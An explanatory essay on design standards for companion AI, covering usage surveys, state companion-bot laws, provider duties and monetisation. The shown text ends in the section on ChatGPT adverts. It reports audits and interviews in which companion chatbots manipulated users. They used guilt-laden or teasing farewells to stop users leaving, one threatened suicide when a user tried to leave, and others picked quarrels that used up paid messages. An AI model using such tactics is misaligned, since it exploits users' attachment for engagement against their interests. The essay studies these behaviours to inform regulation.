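# Design standards for companion AI: disclosure of commercial goals, personality stability and escalation to human help

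## What is an AI companion, and who controls it?

An AI companion is an AI character that someone talks to over time as a friend, partner or confidant. Its words come from a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. A company gives the model a persona, with a name, a manner, a stated history and often a face and a voice. Some people use an app built for companionship, such as Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, while many others use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. In either case, the company that runs the service, called the provider, can change the character or shut it down, and a user who has grown fond of it has little say.

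### One app, one chatbot, and no clean line between them

Replika is easy to classify as an AI companion. Its maker, Luka, offers a friend or romantic partner from the start, and few people download it for help with tasks. It fits the definition in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which describes companions as conversational systems designed to sustain ongoing social relationships, as opposed to assistants for tasks.

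ChatGPT fits that definition badly because OpenAI designed it as a general assistant, but people still fall in love with it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. The gap between products is probably exaggerated, since Replika's users have their own forum. About 10% of posts described a relationship that grew by accident out of a practical task, while 6.5% described one the writer had sought. A language model sorted the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Still, if even a modest share of these relationships start by accident, a product's intended purpose is a poor guide to the role it plays for a particular user.

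So it makes more sense to define a companion by how people use it. ChatGPT is a companion for someone who confides in it every night and a tool for someone who asks it for recipes. The drawback is that a provider can't tell from its product list whether it runs companions, and has to look at how people use its products.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), goes further. It concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from technology and design features that both share. That seems slightly too strong. JCOTS itself cites a test in which dedicated companion apps handled simulated teenage emergencies much worse than general chatbots did, so the type of product is some indication of risk, even though it doesn't show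 which users have a companion.

### The parts behind one persona

Suppose a user types into the app that work was awful again. The app interface, which is all the user sees, sends the message. A safety filter, often a smaller program that sorts text into categories, may check it for signs of danger or forbidden content. Other software then assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions about who the character is and how it should behave. Items from the memory store (the user's name, the boss's name, last week's quarrel) follow, then the recent conversation and the new message. If the provider has a router, it picks which of several models will receive this text. The model writes a reply, a filter may check that too, and the interface shows it under the companion's name and picture.

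The model normally keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. Each time, the software fetches text and pastes it into the model's input again, which feels to the user like a shared past.

Small edits to these parts can have large effects. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) quotes a line from the system prompt that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4, telling the model never to open a reply by praising the user's question. A line like that changes the model's manner in every conversation. Providers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that the change is in the model itself and doesn't depend on an instruction.

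Routing can depend on who the provider thinks the user is. According to JCOTS, Character.AI runs minors' accounts on a separate, more conservative model, and OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and gives apparent minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. If such a system mistakes an adult for a minor, their companion could change even though nobody edited the character.

| Part | What the user can usually change | What the provider can change |
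|---|---|---|
| Model | At most, a choice from a menu | Retrain it, replace it or retire it |
| System prompt | Custom instructions or a character description, which sit alongside the provider's own | All of it, without notice |
| Memory store | Add, correct or delete entries, where the app allows | What the software saves, how long it keeps it, how much the model sees |
| Safety filters | Usually nothing | Which topics to block and how readily |
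| Router | Sometimes an override | Which messages or users go to which model |
| App interface | Name, picture, a voice from a list | Everything, including price and access |

The table leaves out a third party, the company from which many providers rent their model. When that company retires the model, the provider has to move its characters to a new one. A person can instead run a model with published weights (the files that make up the trained model) on a home computer and control every part, though this takes suitable hardware and some skill.

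Some users of ordinary services work hard with the few controls they have. Members of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied advise each other to have the companion describe its own style, save the description, and put it back into the custom instructions whenever the voice starts to change. Most people don't do this. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, 28% said they had told the chatbot how to treat them and 16% said they had customised its personality.

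### How many people have one

Published figures run from 4% to 72%, and most of the spread comes from the questions.

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half (49%) use chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI, but Character.AI use is 7% among adults under 30. JCOTS reports that 14% use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. That figure looks like the sum of Pew's two figures, which would count twice anyone who gave both answers.

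Elon University reports a much higher figure, classifying 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". But respondents qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group had used one to entertain themselves, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had used one when lonely make up a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%.

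In the same survey, run by Rainie and Husser (2026), the answers also depended greatly on the wording. Given three descriptions to choose from, 17% of the group said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% called it just a tool. Asked later whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said they did. ChatGPT was the product 54% used most, and 1% used Character.AI most. Replika and Nomi were not listed, so their users would have had to tick "other", which 1% did.

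Estimates for teenagers are much further apart. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025), and it told the teenagers that ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used them that way. Michael Robb, the researcher behind the figure, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large.

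The 72% is better read as the share who have at some point chatted socially with an AI, in any product. Pew's 2025 survey of the same age group, which JCOTS cites, found that 64% used chatbots for any purpose and 9% used Character.AI. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, also reports Pew's findings that 16% of American teenagers use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The share who have ever used something will always be higher than the share who use it now, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

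Gallup conducted the newest large survey, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians who had used AI as a companion rated the companionship high in quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland, and "medium" was the most common rating in most countries.

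There are few good current counts of people who use the dedicated apps. Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected figures showing that Replika had over 30 million registered users in August 2024 and Character.AI had 20 million users in March 2024, but a registration count includes everyone who tried the app once and left. Surveys do agree that the dedicated apps account for a small share of use. JCOTS notes that in Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that about a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year, and that only 5% had used a product marketed for companionship. A rule that covered only the dedicated apps would therefore miss most of the people it was meant for.

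### What counts as a companion in law

American states began passing laws on companion chatbots after several teenagers died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots. Twelve states had done so by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares their laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

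Most of the twelve state laws cover a chatbot only if it has humanlike features and sustains a relationship over multiple interactions. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game.

Two Virginia bills from 2026, neither of which has become law, show how the choice of definition affects which products are covered. The House bill used a narrow definition, covering systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by retaining information about the user, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. That plainly includes Replika and might include ChatGPT with its memory switched on. The Senate bill covered almost any chatbot that keeps track of a conversation,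 including ChatGPT, but it applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A small app selling AI girlfriends could therefore have been covered by the House bill but not the Senate bill.

Neither kind of statute defines a companion by how people use it, and it's not obvious that one could. A provider needs to know whether a law applies to it before launch, when there are no users to observe. The broad definition avoids this problem by covering every provider, but it also puts duties on providers of chatbots that hardly anyone befriends.

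### Three standards, and what might make them binding

Three standards for companions follow from the provider's position. Commercial disclosure requires the provider to tell users how it earns money from them and how that could shape what the companion says. Personality stability requires the provider to keep the persona steady, or to give fair warning before changing or ending it. Escalation requires the provider to bring in a person who can help when a user is in danger.

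How much any of these protects a user depends on the kind of rule behind it. For example, if a provider promises in a blog post to give thirty days' notice before closing a companion, that is a voluntary commitment, and the provider can quietly drop it. Most of the protections for minors that the large companies now advertise are also voluntary, and JCOTS complains of shifting terms, poor follow-through and little information on whether they work. If the promise is in the terms of service, it is a contract term, and a user may have a claim when the provider breaks it. But the provider wrote the contract and has usually kept the right to amend it.

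A technical standard is a specification that an expert body agrees on and publishes. In 2026, the engineers' association IEEE issued one, a recommended practice on emulated empathy in AI systems that act as partners to their users. Such a standard could define adequate notice precisely and specify how an auditor would check for it, but it binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it. Only a law would bind every provider within its scope, including those that never promised anything, and give a public authority the power to enforce the thirty-day period.

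## What does a provider owe to someone attached to its product?

In 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika app, and users whose companions seemed to turn cold said the company had betrayed them. People may be annoyed when a word processor loses a feature they rely on, but few would call it a betrayal. Lange (2026), a philosopher in Munich, argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the Replika users had a real complaint. He thinks a provider does wrong when it designs a product to create the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping a power over the companion that nobody has over a friend. His argument concerns who controls the companion's behaviour, and from where, and takes no view on whether the AI has feelings.

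### Why a companion can't be one half of a friendship

Friends expect each other to be committed, safe to confide in, and able to make amends when they cause hurt. Lange claims that a relationship can support these expectations only if it meets three conditions, though one that meets all three may still be bad.

Independence means that each party's contribution comes from that party rather than from an outsider's specifications. A friend's upbringing shaped her, but her warmth is now her own, and she would keep it even if someone pressed her to drop it. A companion AI's provider specifies how warm it should be, how it should talk and what it should refuse, and the model generates its replies within those limits.

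Non-control means that no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves towards the other. Lange compares the companion with a nanny. Parents set a nanny's duties and hours and can dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. A provider determines what the companion is like, can rewrite its temperament without resistance, and can end it. Someone might hold one of these powers in a human relationship, but no outsider holds all three.

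Non-substitutability means that no outsider can replace one party while the relationship officially continues. A patient whose doctor retires starts a new relationship with the next doctor. But a provider can replace the model behind a companion and keep the name, picture and chat history, so the user continues the same conversation with a different model.

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to dispute. Models produce replies that nobody at the company foresaw, and users shape a companion through their settings and feedback. Lange grants both points but answers that all this happens within limits the provider can change. That seems right, but it makes independence look the same as non-control, since on this account the companion's warmth isn't its own because someone else can rewrite it. The argument loses little if it rests on the other two conditions.

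A provider has what Lange calls unilateral relationship revision power when it can change how a companion behaves without the user being able to hold it to account within the conversation. He illustrates this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane finds out, she can't hold Christian to the words, because they weren't his, and nothing she says to Christian addresses Cyrano as her partner. Similarly, a user can tell a companion that it has become distant, but the companion didn't decide to change, and the people who did aren't part of the conversation.

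A companion's expressions of care don't commit anyone in the conversation to anything, and the company that controls what the user has confided is outside the conversation. After a bad update, the user has nobody in the conversation who can apologise or be forgiven. Lange thinks reversing the update doesn't help with this, because the reversal is just another product decision. The user can still write to customer support or sue. Lange replies that these remedies treat the user as a customer, which is true, but good complaint handling would probably remove much of the grievance.

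### How reliance creates an obligation

A companion provider's power to change its product at will matters because the provider sets out to create attachment, using memory, a named persona, gradually deepening intimacy and training for engagement. The power isn't wrong by itself. The maker of a calculator app has it too, but doesn't encourage users to confide in the app.

Lange's next premise, which he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations about that reliance. Suppose a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust, and he comes to count on her and talk to her about his fears, ambitions and family. Saying that she never formally promised anything and that he chose to trust her wouldn't free her from that obligation, and neither would a disclaimer in the contract. If she was following her firm's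 playbook, with personalised scripts and scheduled follow-up calls, the firm has an obligation to the client, whatever she may owe him as well. It designed the method, knew what it would do and profited from it, and a companion AI provider is in the same position.

A firm that encourages people to rely on its product must give them the protections that such reliance calls for, but it doesn't have to keep the relationship going forever.

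Lange also makes the more ambitious claim that the firm would do wrong even if it gave notice of every change, compensated clients fairly and honoured every contract, because it would still create expectations of personal constancy while keeping the power to disappoint them. This is harder to accept. Schools and hospitals reassign staff whom people have come to depend on, and fair notice and a decent handover seem to be most of what people can ask of them. Lange could reply that a teacher is at least a real party to the relationship while it lasts. But the case for standards needs only the claim about reliance, which is much harder to deny.

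The wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning that there is a weighty reason against such a design, but other considerations can outweigh it. It may be fine to offer a companion that does far more good than harm, for example, but the provider still has duties to the people who rely on it.

Lange thinks the obligation is weaker, but still exists, for a general chatbot that nobody designed as a companion. In Lange's view, a provider that can foresee people using its chatbot for companionship, and permits it, must either design the product to steer them away from that use or accept the duties that come with it. Extending the obligation to general chatbots matters a great deal because only a small share of AI companionship happens in dedicated apps. OpenAI can foresee this use, since its own head of model behaviour, whom Lange cites, wrote in 2025 that users increasingly confide in ChatGPT.

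### What Lange would have providers do

Lange derives three design principles, which he says can mitigate the problem without removing it.

Commitment calibration means that a companion shouldn't express commitments that its provider won't keep. If a companion tells a user that it will always be there, the provider should honor what that implies or stop the companion from saying it. This supports the standard of personality stability. Stopping the companion from saying it costs the provider almost nothing, though the product loses some of its charm.

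The principle of separation would keep the provider's commercial interests apart from its control over the persona. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect existing relationships, mandatory notice periods, and limits on making money from users' intimate disclosures. The principle supports disclosure of commercial goals but goes further, because a user who knows about a conflict of interest is still exposed to it.

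Continuity assurance applies to any provider that implies more permanence than it can guarantee. The provider should either stop implying that permanence or offer substitutes, such as advance notice of personality changes with a period for opting out, a portable copy of the user's history, and help with the transition when a service closes. This is nearly identical to the stability standard. However, a failing company may be unable to keep these promises. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *It's Time for Accountability*, 2026). If a provider goes bankrupt, users would still have any chat history they had already downloaded, but they might not get the help they were promised.

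None of the three principles deals with a user in danger, so the case for escalation has to come mainly from somewhere else.

### A duty of care and a duty of loyalty

American law lets people sue companies that fail to take reasonable care, but this offers users of companion AI little help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) found that such suits had mostly failed against makers of video games, fast food and social media. Companies argued successfully that the plaintiff's existing problems had caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen a suicide, or that the risk was too obvious to need a warning. By late 2025, several courts had treated some failure-to-warn claims as potentially viable. But a plaintiff claiming purely emotional harm has to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved intolerably, which someone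 grieving over an altered companion could rarely do.

In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) propose a much broader, open-ended duty of care. They compared the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own policies, and concluded that all of them focus on specified risks and do little to limit the provider's power over its users. Under the proposed duty, a provider would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, and meeting a list of specific requirements wouldn't be enough to show that it had done so.

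Acting in someone's best interests goes beyond what a duty of care usually involves and is closer to the loyalty that a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, owes to a client. Suppose a provider trains its companion to sound hurt whenever a user says goodnight, because this keeps people talking. A user who only lost some sleep would probably fail in a negligence claim, because a court would look for foreseeable harm and ask whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider is in breach as soon as it puts retention ahead of the user's interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, compares this to a trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture from which she profits, which breaches her duty even if the investment does well.

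Lange's fiduciary account includes duties of care, loyalty, candour and good faith. Candour requires a provider to tell users about material changes in advance and give reasons. Good faith limits the grounds on which it may make those changes. Care requires it to look for harm among its users and to have a documented way of responding. Loyalty and candour support the standard on commercial disclosure, candour and good faith support the one on personality stability, and care supports the one on escalation to human help.

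Loyalty could also demand far more than disclosure. In Lange's account, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise keep it from affecting decisions. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must stop the activity. He suggests separate teams for engagement and persona design, with outside review, but doubts that this is enough while the provider also trains the model to increase engagement. Some providers would have to stop optimising for retention.

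The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised earlier proposals to treat all digital platforms as fiduciaries. Their objections include that such businesses have a built-in conflict of interest, that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, and that a reassuring label could crowd out tougher rules. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to long-term use of AI assistants and offering it as an addition to regulation. This addresses the concern about crowding out, at least in theory, but not the conflict of interest in a business that depends on retaining users.

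North Carolina's *Senate Bill 963*, introduced in May 2026, shows how a statute might require loyalty. It would forbid designs that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests" and require platforms to have reasonably effective systems to detect and respond to emergencies. Platforms offering companionship would also need systems to "detect and prevent emotional dependence", putting the user's well-being ahead of engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt something narrower, a duty of care covering reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, with safety evaluations and public results.

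### Do the objections hold?

Most users know that a companion is software. Fraser and colleagues accept this but add that people can still become deeply involved, sometimes by deliberately letting themselves experience the exchange as human. Lange replies that the design creates expectations whatever users believe, and that providers intend it to. He probably claims too much when he calls these expectations warranted, since a companion's warmth is poor evidence that it will last to someone who knows a company runs it. But a user can know that her companion is software without knowing that the provider will retire its model in March or that retention targets shaped its replies, and she has no way to find out. The fact that users already know they are talking to software is a reason not to rely on reminders that the companion isn't human, but it doesn't weaken the case for disclosing the provider's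 plans and interests.

The comparison with fiction is more awkward. Readers were upset when Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes, but hardly anyone thinks he owed them advance notice. Lange agrees that a novelist has complete control over a character, but says that a companion, unlike Holmes, encourages users to expect a relationship by interacting with them over time. Readers also kept the old stories, while an update can overwrite the companion that a user had. This answers the objection for novels but works less well for online games whose characters flirt with players and remember them. Lange should probably accept that some of those games create the same obligations.

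Some adults understand all of this and want a companion anyway. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes designing chatbots as fiduciaries that act as advisers, not moral authorities. Such a chatbot could warn a user about vaping and still answer a question about vapes. Lange goes further in the user's favour. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is good for people. Even if the developer announces the change in advance and accepts a loss of engagement, he argues, it wrongs users who had settled into the earlier version, because they never authorised it to decide what was good for them. He makes exceptions for legal requirements, abuse prevention and the protection of minors.

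Respect for adult choice supports keeping a companion's personality stable, but it weighs against a duty to prevent emotional dependence, which in the North Carolina bill covers adults as well as children. The strength of this objection depends largely on how dependence is defined. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law by three advocacy groups, lists distress at the prospect of losing access as one sign of dependence. By that test, almost anyone fond of a companion might count as dependent. The model law avoids most of the problem by requiring providers to disable risky design features only for minors, but the objection still applies to a broader duty that covers adults.

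Companions also do some people good. Knox and colleagues cite research in which companions relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and they mention uses such as rehearsing a difficult conversation. These benefits are a good argument against a ban but a weak one for letting providers avoid the standards, because a user who benefits from a companion has more to lose when it changes. There is also a risk in Lange's rule for general chatbots, which lets a provider choose between accepting duties and steering users away. A provider could find it cheaper to steer users away, and people who were getting real comfort would lose it.

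The strongest objection to duties of care and loyalty is that they are vague. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that such duties leave companies unsure how to comply and invite frivolous lawsuits. It predicts that services would protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices already work under fiduciary duties. But they have long experience of what those duties require, and companion providers have no comparable body of practice.

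Fraser and colleagues expect providers to press for detailed rules. They note that Britain began with a broad duty of care for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules that protect a company from liability if it follows them. They consider this a failure, and would instead limit an open-ended duty through established legal concepts such as reasonableness, with regulators and industry developing guidance together. But if following the guidance is never sufficient to meet the duty, a developer can follow all of it and still not know whether its product is lawful.

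Winters and colleagues take the other approach and treat chatbots as products. Their bill would require an hourly notice that the chatbot isn't human, ban the use of chats to target advertising, and give users a right to download their conversations. Fairplay, one of the groups behind the bill, says that legislators introduced it in seven states in 2026 and that a bill in Congress, H.R. 9619, draws on it. Even this bill uses the term "unreasonable risk" in places and leaves the attorney general to work out the details in regulations. Some vagueness is therefore unavoidable, but it matters whether a regulator settles the meaning before launch or a court does so after someone has been hurt. For commercial disclosure, notice of changes and crisis response, specific rules seem the better starting point, with a general duty as a backstop for harms that the people writing the rules didn't foresee.

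## How do companion apps earn money, and how does that shape what the companion says?

A provider and its user often want the same thing, since people will pay for a companion that cheers them up. But their interests conflict when the user wants to stop chatting and the provider earns more if she continues. How often that happens depends partly on what the provider charges for.

Dedicated companion apps are still a small business. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that 337 such apps were earning revenue worldwide and projected a combined income of a little over $120 million for 2025, according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. ChatGPT's adverts alone were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), though most of that presumably has nothing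 to do with companionship.

### What each source of revenue rewards

A subscription is a flat monthly or yearly fee, so the provider earns the same amount however much the subscriber talks. Because the provider pays for the computing power behind each reply, someone who chats for ten minutes a week and never cancels is more profitable than someone who chats all night for the same price. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, argue that subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts all benefit from longer engagement. Subscription income does grow with the number of months people stay subscribed, but not obviously with the minutes they spend chatting, so the provider's main incentive is to keep them from cancelling.

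In-app currency is virtual money that users buy with real money and spend on things like clothes for the companion or extra pictures. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues found it in all five apps they audited for *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin. The currency obscures what things cost and leaves users with small balances that give them a reason to come back. Providers gain from frequent small purchases, and users are probably most willing to make one when they are absorbed in a conversation.

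Some apps charge for intimacy, such as sexual images, a better memory or a higher "relationship level". The provider then gains by making users want more intimacy and withholding some of it until they pay. Some users are glad to pay. One man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) chose the app Kindroid because it would generate explicit pictures that Replika and Nomi would not.

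An app that shows adverts earns more when sessions are longer, because it can show more of them, and when it knows what the user might buy. A provider can also earn money indirectly from conversations by using them to improve its model or choose adverts, which gives it a reason to prefer a companion that encourages users to say more about themselves. Rauh and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allow the use of data for "any purpose". The value of this data is hard to estimate because a better model brings in money through renewals, not as a separate line of income.

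### How a retention target reaches the companion's words

Suppose a provider wants to raise the share of new users who are still active after a month from 20% to 25%. That target can affect the companion's replies in several ways, even if nobody at the company tells it to plead with people to stay.

Training is the hardest to see from outside. The provider logs conversations and records which replies came before another message, a longer session or a return the next day. It trains a second model to predict those outcomes from the text of a reply, then adjusts the companion's model to produce replies that score well. If a hurt tone keeps people talking, this training will make hurt replies more common, even if nobody at the company would approve of them. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a chatbot popular in China, as one that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. Most providers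 don't publish what they train for, so claims that other apps do the same are usually inferences. A companion can also become flattering without any retention target. De Freitas and colleagues point to research that traces flattery in chatbots to training on the replies people prefer.

Changing the system prompt is quicker. A company could add one line instructing the model to end every reply with a question. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study described companions that did this almost every time, but the habit could come from a prompt, training or both, and the transcript looks the same in each case.

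Notifications and paywalls are easier to document because anyone with the app can see them. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for enabling notifications. Paradot told its user that it was creating memories of their conversations, and when the user clicked to read them, it showed an offer to upgrade.

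A companion may be clingy for reasons other than the provider's business model. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of jealous lovers and tearful farewells, and on many apps another user wrote the character. In those cases the provider is responsible for failing to test for the behaviour, or for finding it and not correcting it. The business models and the companions' messages are well documented, but for most apps the causal link between them is a reasonable guess.

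### The Dublin audit

Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users towards what benefits the provider at the users' expense. Their definition doesn't require the designer to have intended this, so they could study the apps without knowing the companies' intentions.

From a list of over 130 apps, the researchers picked the five most used that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character. One researcher then followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone, in three rounds. The researcher created an account and a character, explored everything available without paying, then bought some currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also returned after gaps of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app had sent. Two people independently marked up the recordings of the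 second and third rounds and then compared notes.

Researchers counted 87 dark patterns in information flow (what an app tells users and when) and 100 in choice architecture (which options it offers and how it presents them). They also recorded 171 instances of humanlike design, such as a character that claimed to be hungry or suggested going out for coffee.

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Humanlike design |
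|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 171 |

These counts are a poor basis for ranking the apps. An app with more screens and features has more places where dark patterns can be found, and a tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts as much as a false statement about what a subscription includes. The annotators rarely disagreed about the patterns in the table, but they disagreed more often (11 times out of 89) about a separate category of dark patterns that earlier research hadn't described. Many of those disagreements were about whether something was manipulation or just marketing.

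More than half of the choice-architecture patterns presented options unevenly, mostly through buttons. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it would probably see the prices every day. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video advert each time the user opened a chat. Replika, Linky and Paradot have relationship levels that unlock features such as greater "intimacy" as the user progresses. Replika also shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar expresses pleasure when the user buys it something.

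Of the 171 humanlike features, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in text the model generated, and the researchers couldn't separate the two in the remaining 20. The distinction matters for judging intent, because a model might produce a needy sentence that nobody planned, but somebody at Luka decided that Replika should keep a "diary" of what the companion did and thought while the user was away.

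The audit describes what a new user encountered in November 2025. It can't show how a companion behaves after six months or how any of these features affect people. The test account was set up as a man looking for a female character, which may have affected how much sexual content appeared. The team also searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews and found similar complaints, including subscriptions that failed to unlock the promised features. The search selected the most relevant reviews, so it can't show how common these complaints are.

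### What happens when the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, which is a convenient moment to study because the user has just said she wants to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

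Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. It is only one app and differs from the others in purpose and ownership, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

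The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which can also be ordinary politeness. But about a quarter of all replies used only other tactics, such as implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at a secret or describing the companion physically holding the user back.

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye, which Jessie answered with a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When Jessie said she wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Needy and coercive replies also kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but by less. When Jessie said she existed solely for them, people stayed for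 42 seconds and sent about one message.

De Freitas and colleagues describe this as up to a fourteenfold increase in engagement, though the increase was only 82 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one told Jessie to take care of herself.

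The participants had just met Jessie, and the study paid them to talk to her. A second experiment found that hinting at one more thing worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of chat, so the tactic doesn't depend on much of a relationship. Neither experiment shows how the tactic affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. That person might find it harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

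In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, but only 43 after the hint of one more thing. Competition might therefore remove the crudest pleading but leave the hint, which is the most effective tactic. Users have some defence against it, since HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an abstract for a talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to stay out of curiosity.

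### Companions that resist a break-up

The best evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. In September 2026, Chen and Hiniker reported interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25, using products including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it said it would kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

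The cause of that threat isn't clear. A user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part as written. Character.AI still let it say this to someone who was trying to leave. When a man whose partner was ChatGPT mentioned that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so it's less likely that anyone scripted that sort of reply for a companion.

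Another user in the study said that her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would get angry and block her, and that she then had to win him back. The app allows a certain number of free messages a day, and the arguments used them up quickly, after which she had to pay for more. Nobody has shown that the provider designed the arguments for this purpose. But an app that charges by the message earns more when quarrels lead users to send more messages, and a provider that trains its model to increase revenue or message counts would be rewarding quarrels, even if unintentionally.

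Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through social media, partly by approaching people who had posted about their relationships, and the participants chose which excerpts to share. Their study therefore shows that these things happen in several products, but not how often. The farewell audit is better evidence of frequency, and it makes the interviews hard to dismiss as a few strange cases.

### Adverts in general chatbots

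Most AI companionship happens in general chatbots, so ChatGPT's adverts may affect more people than everything the dedicated companion apps do. OpenAI launched the adverts in early 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

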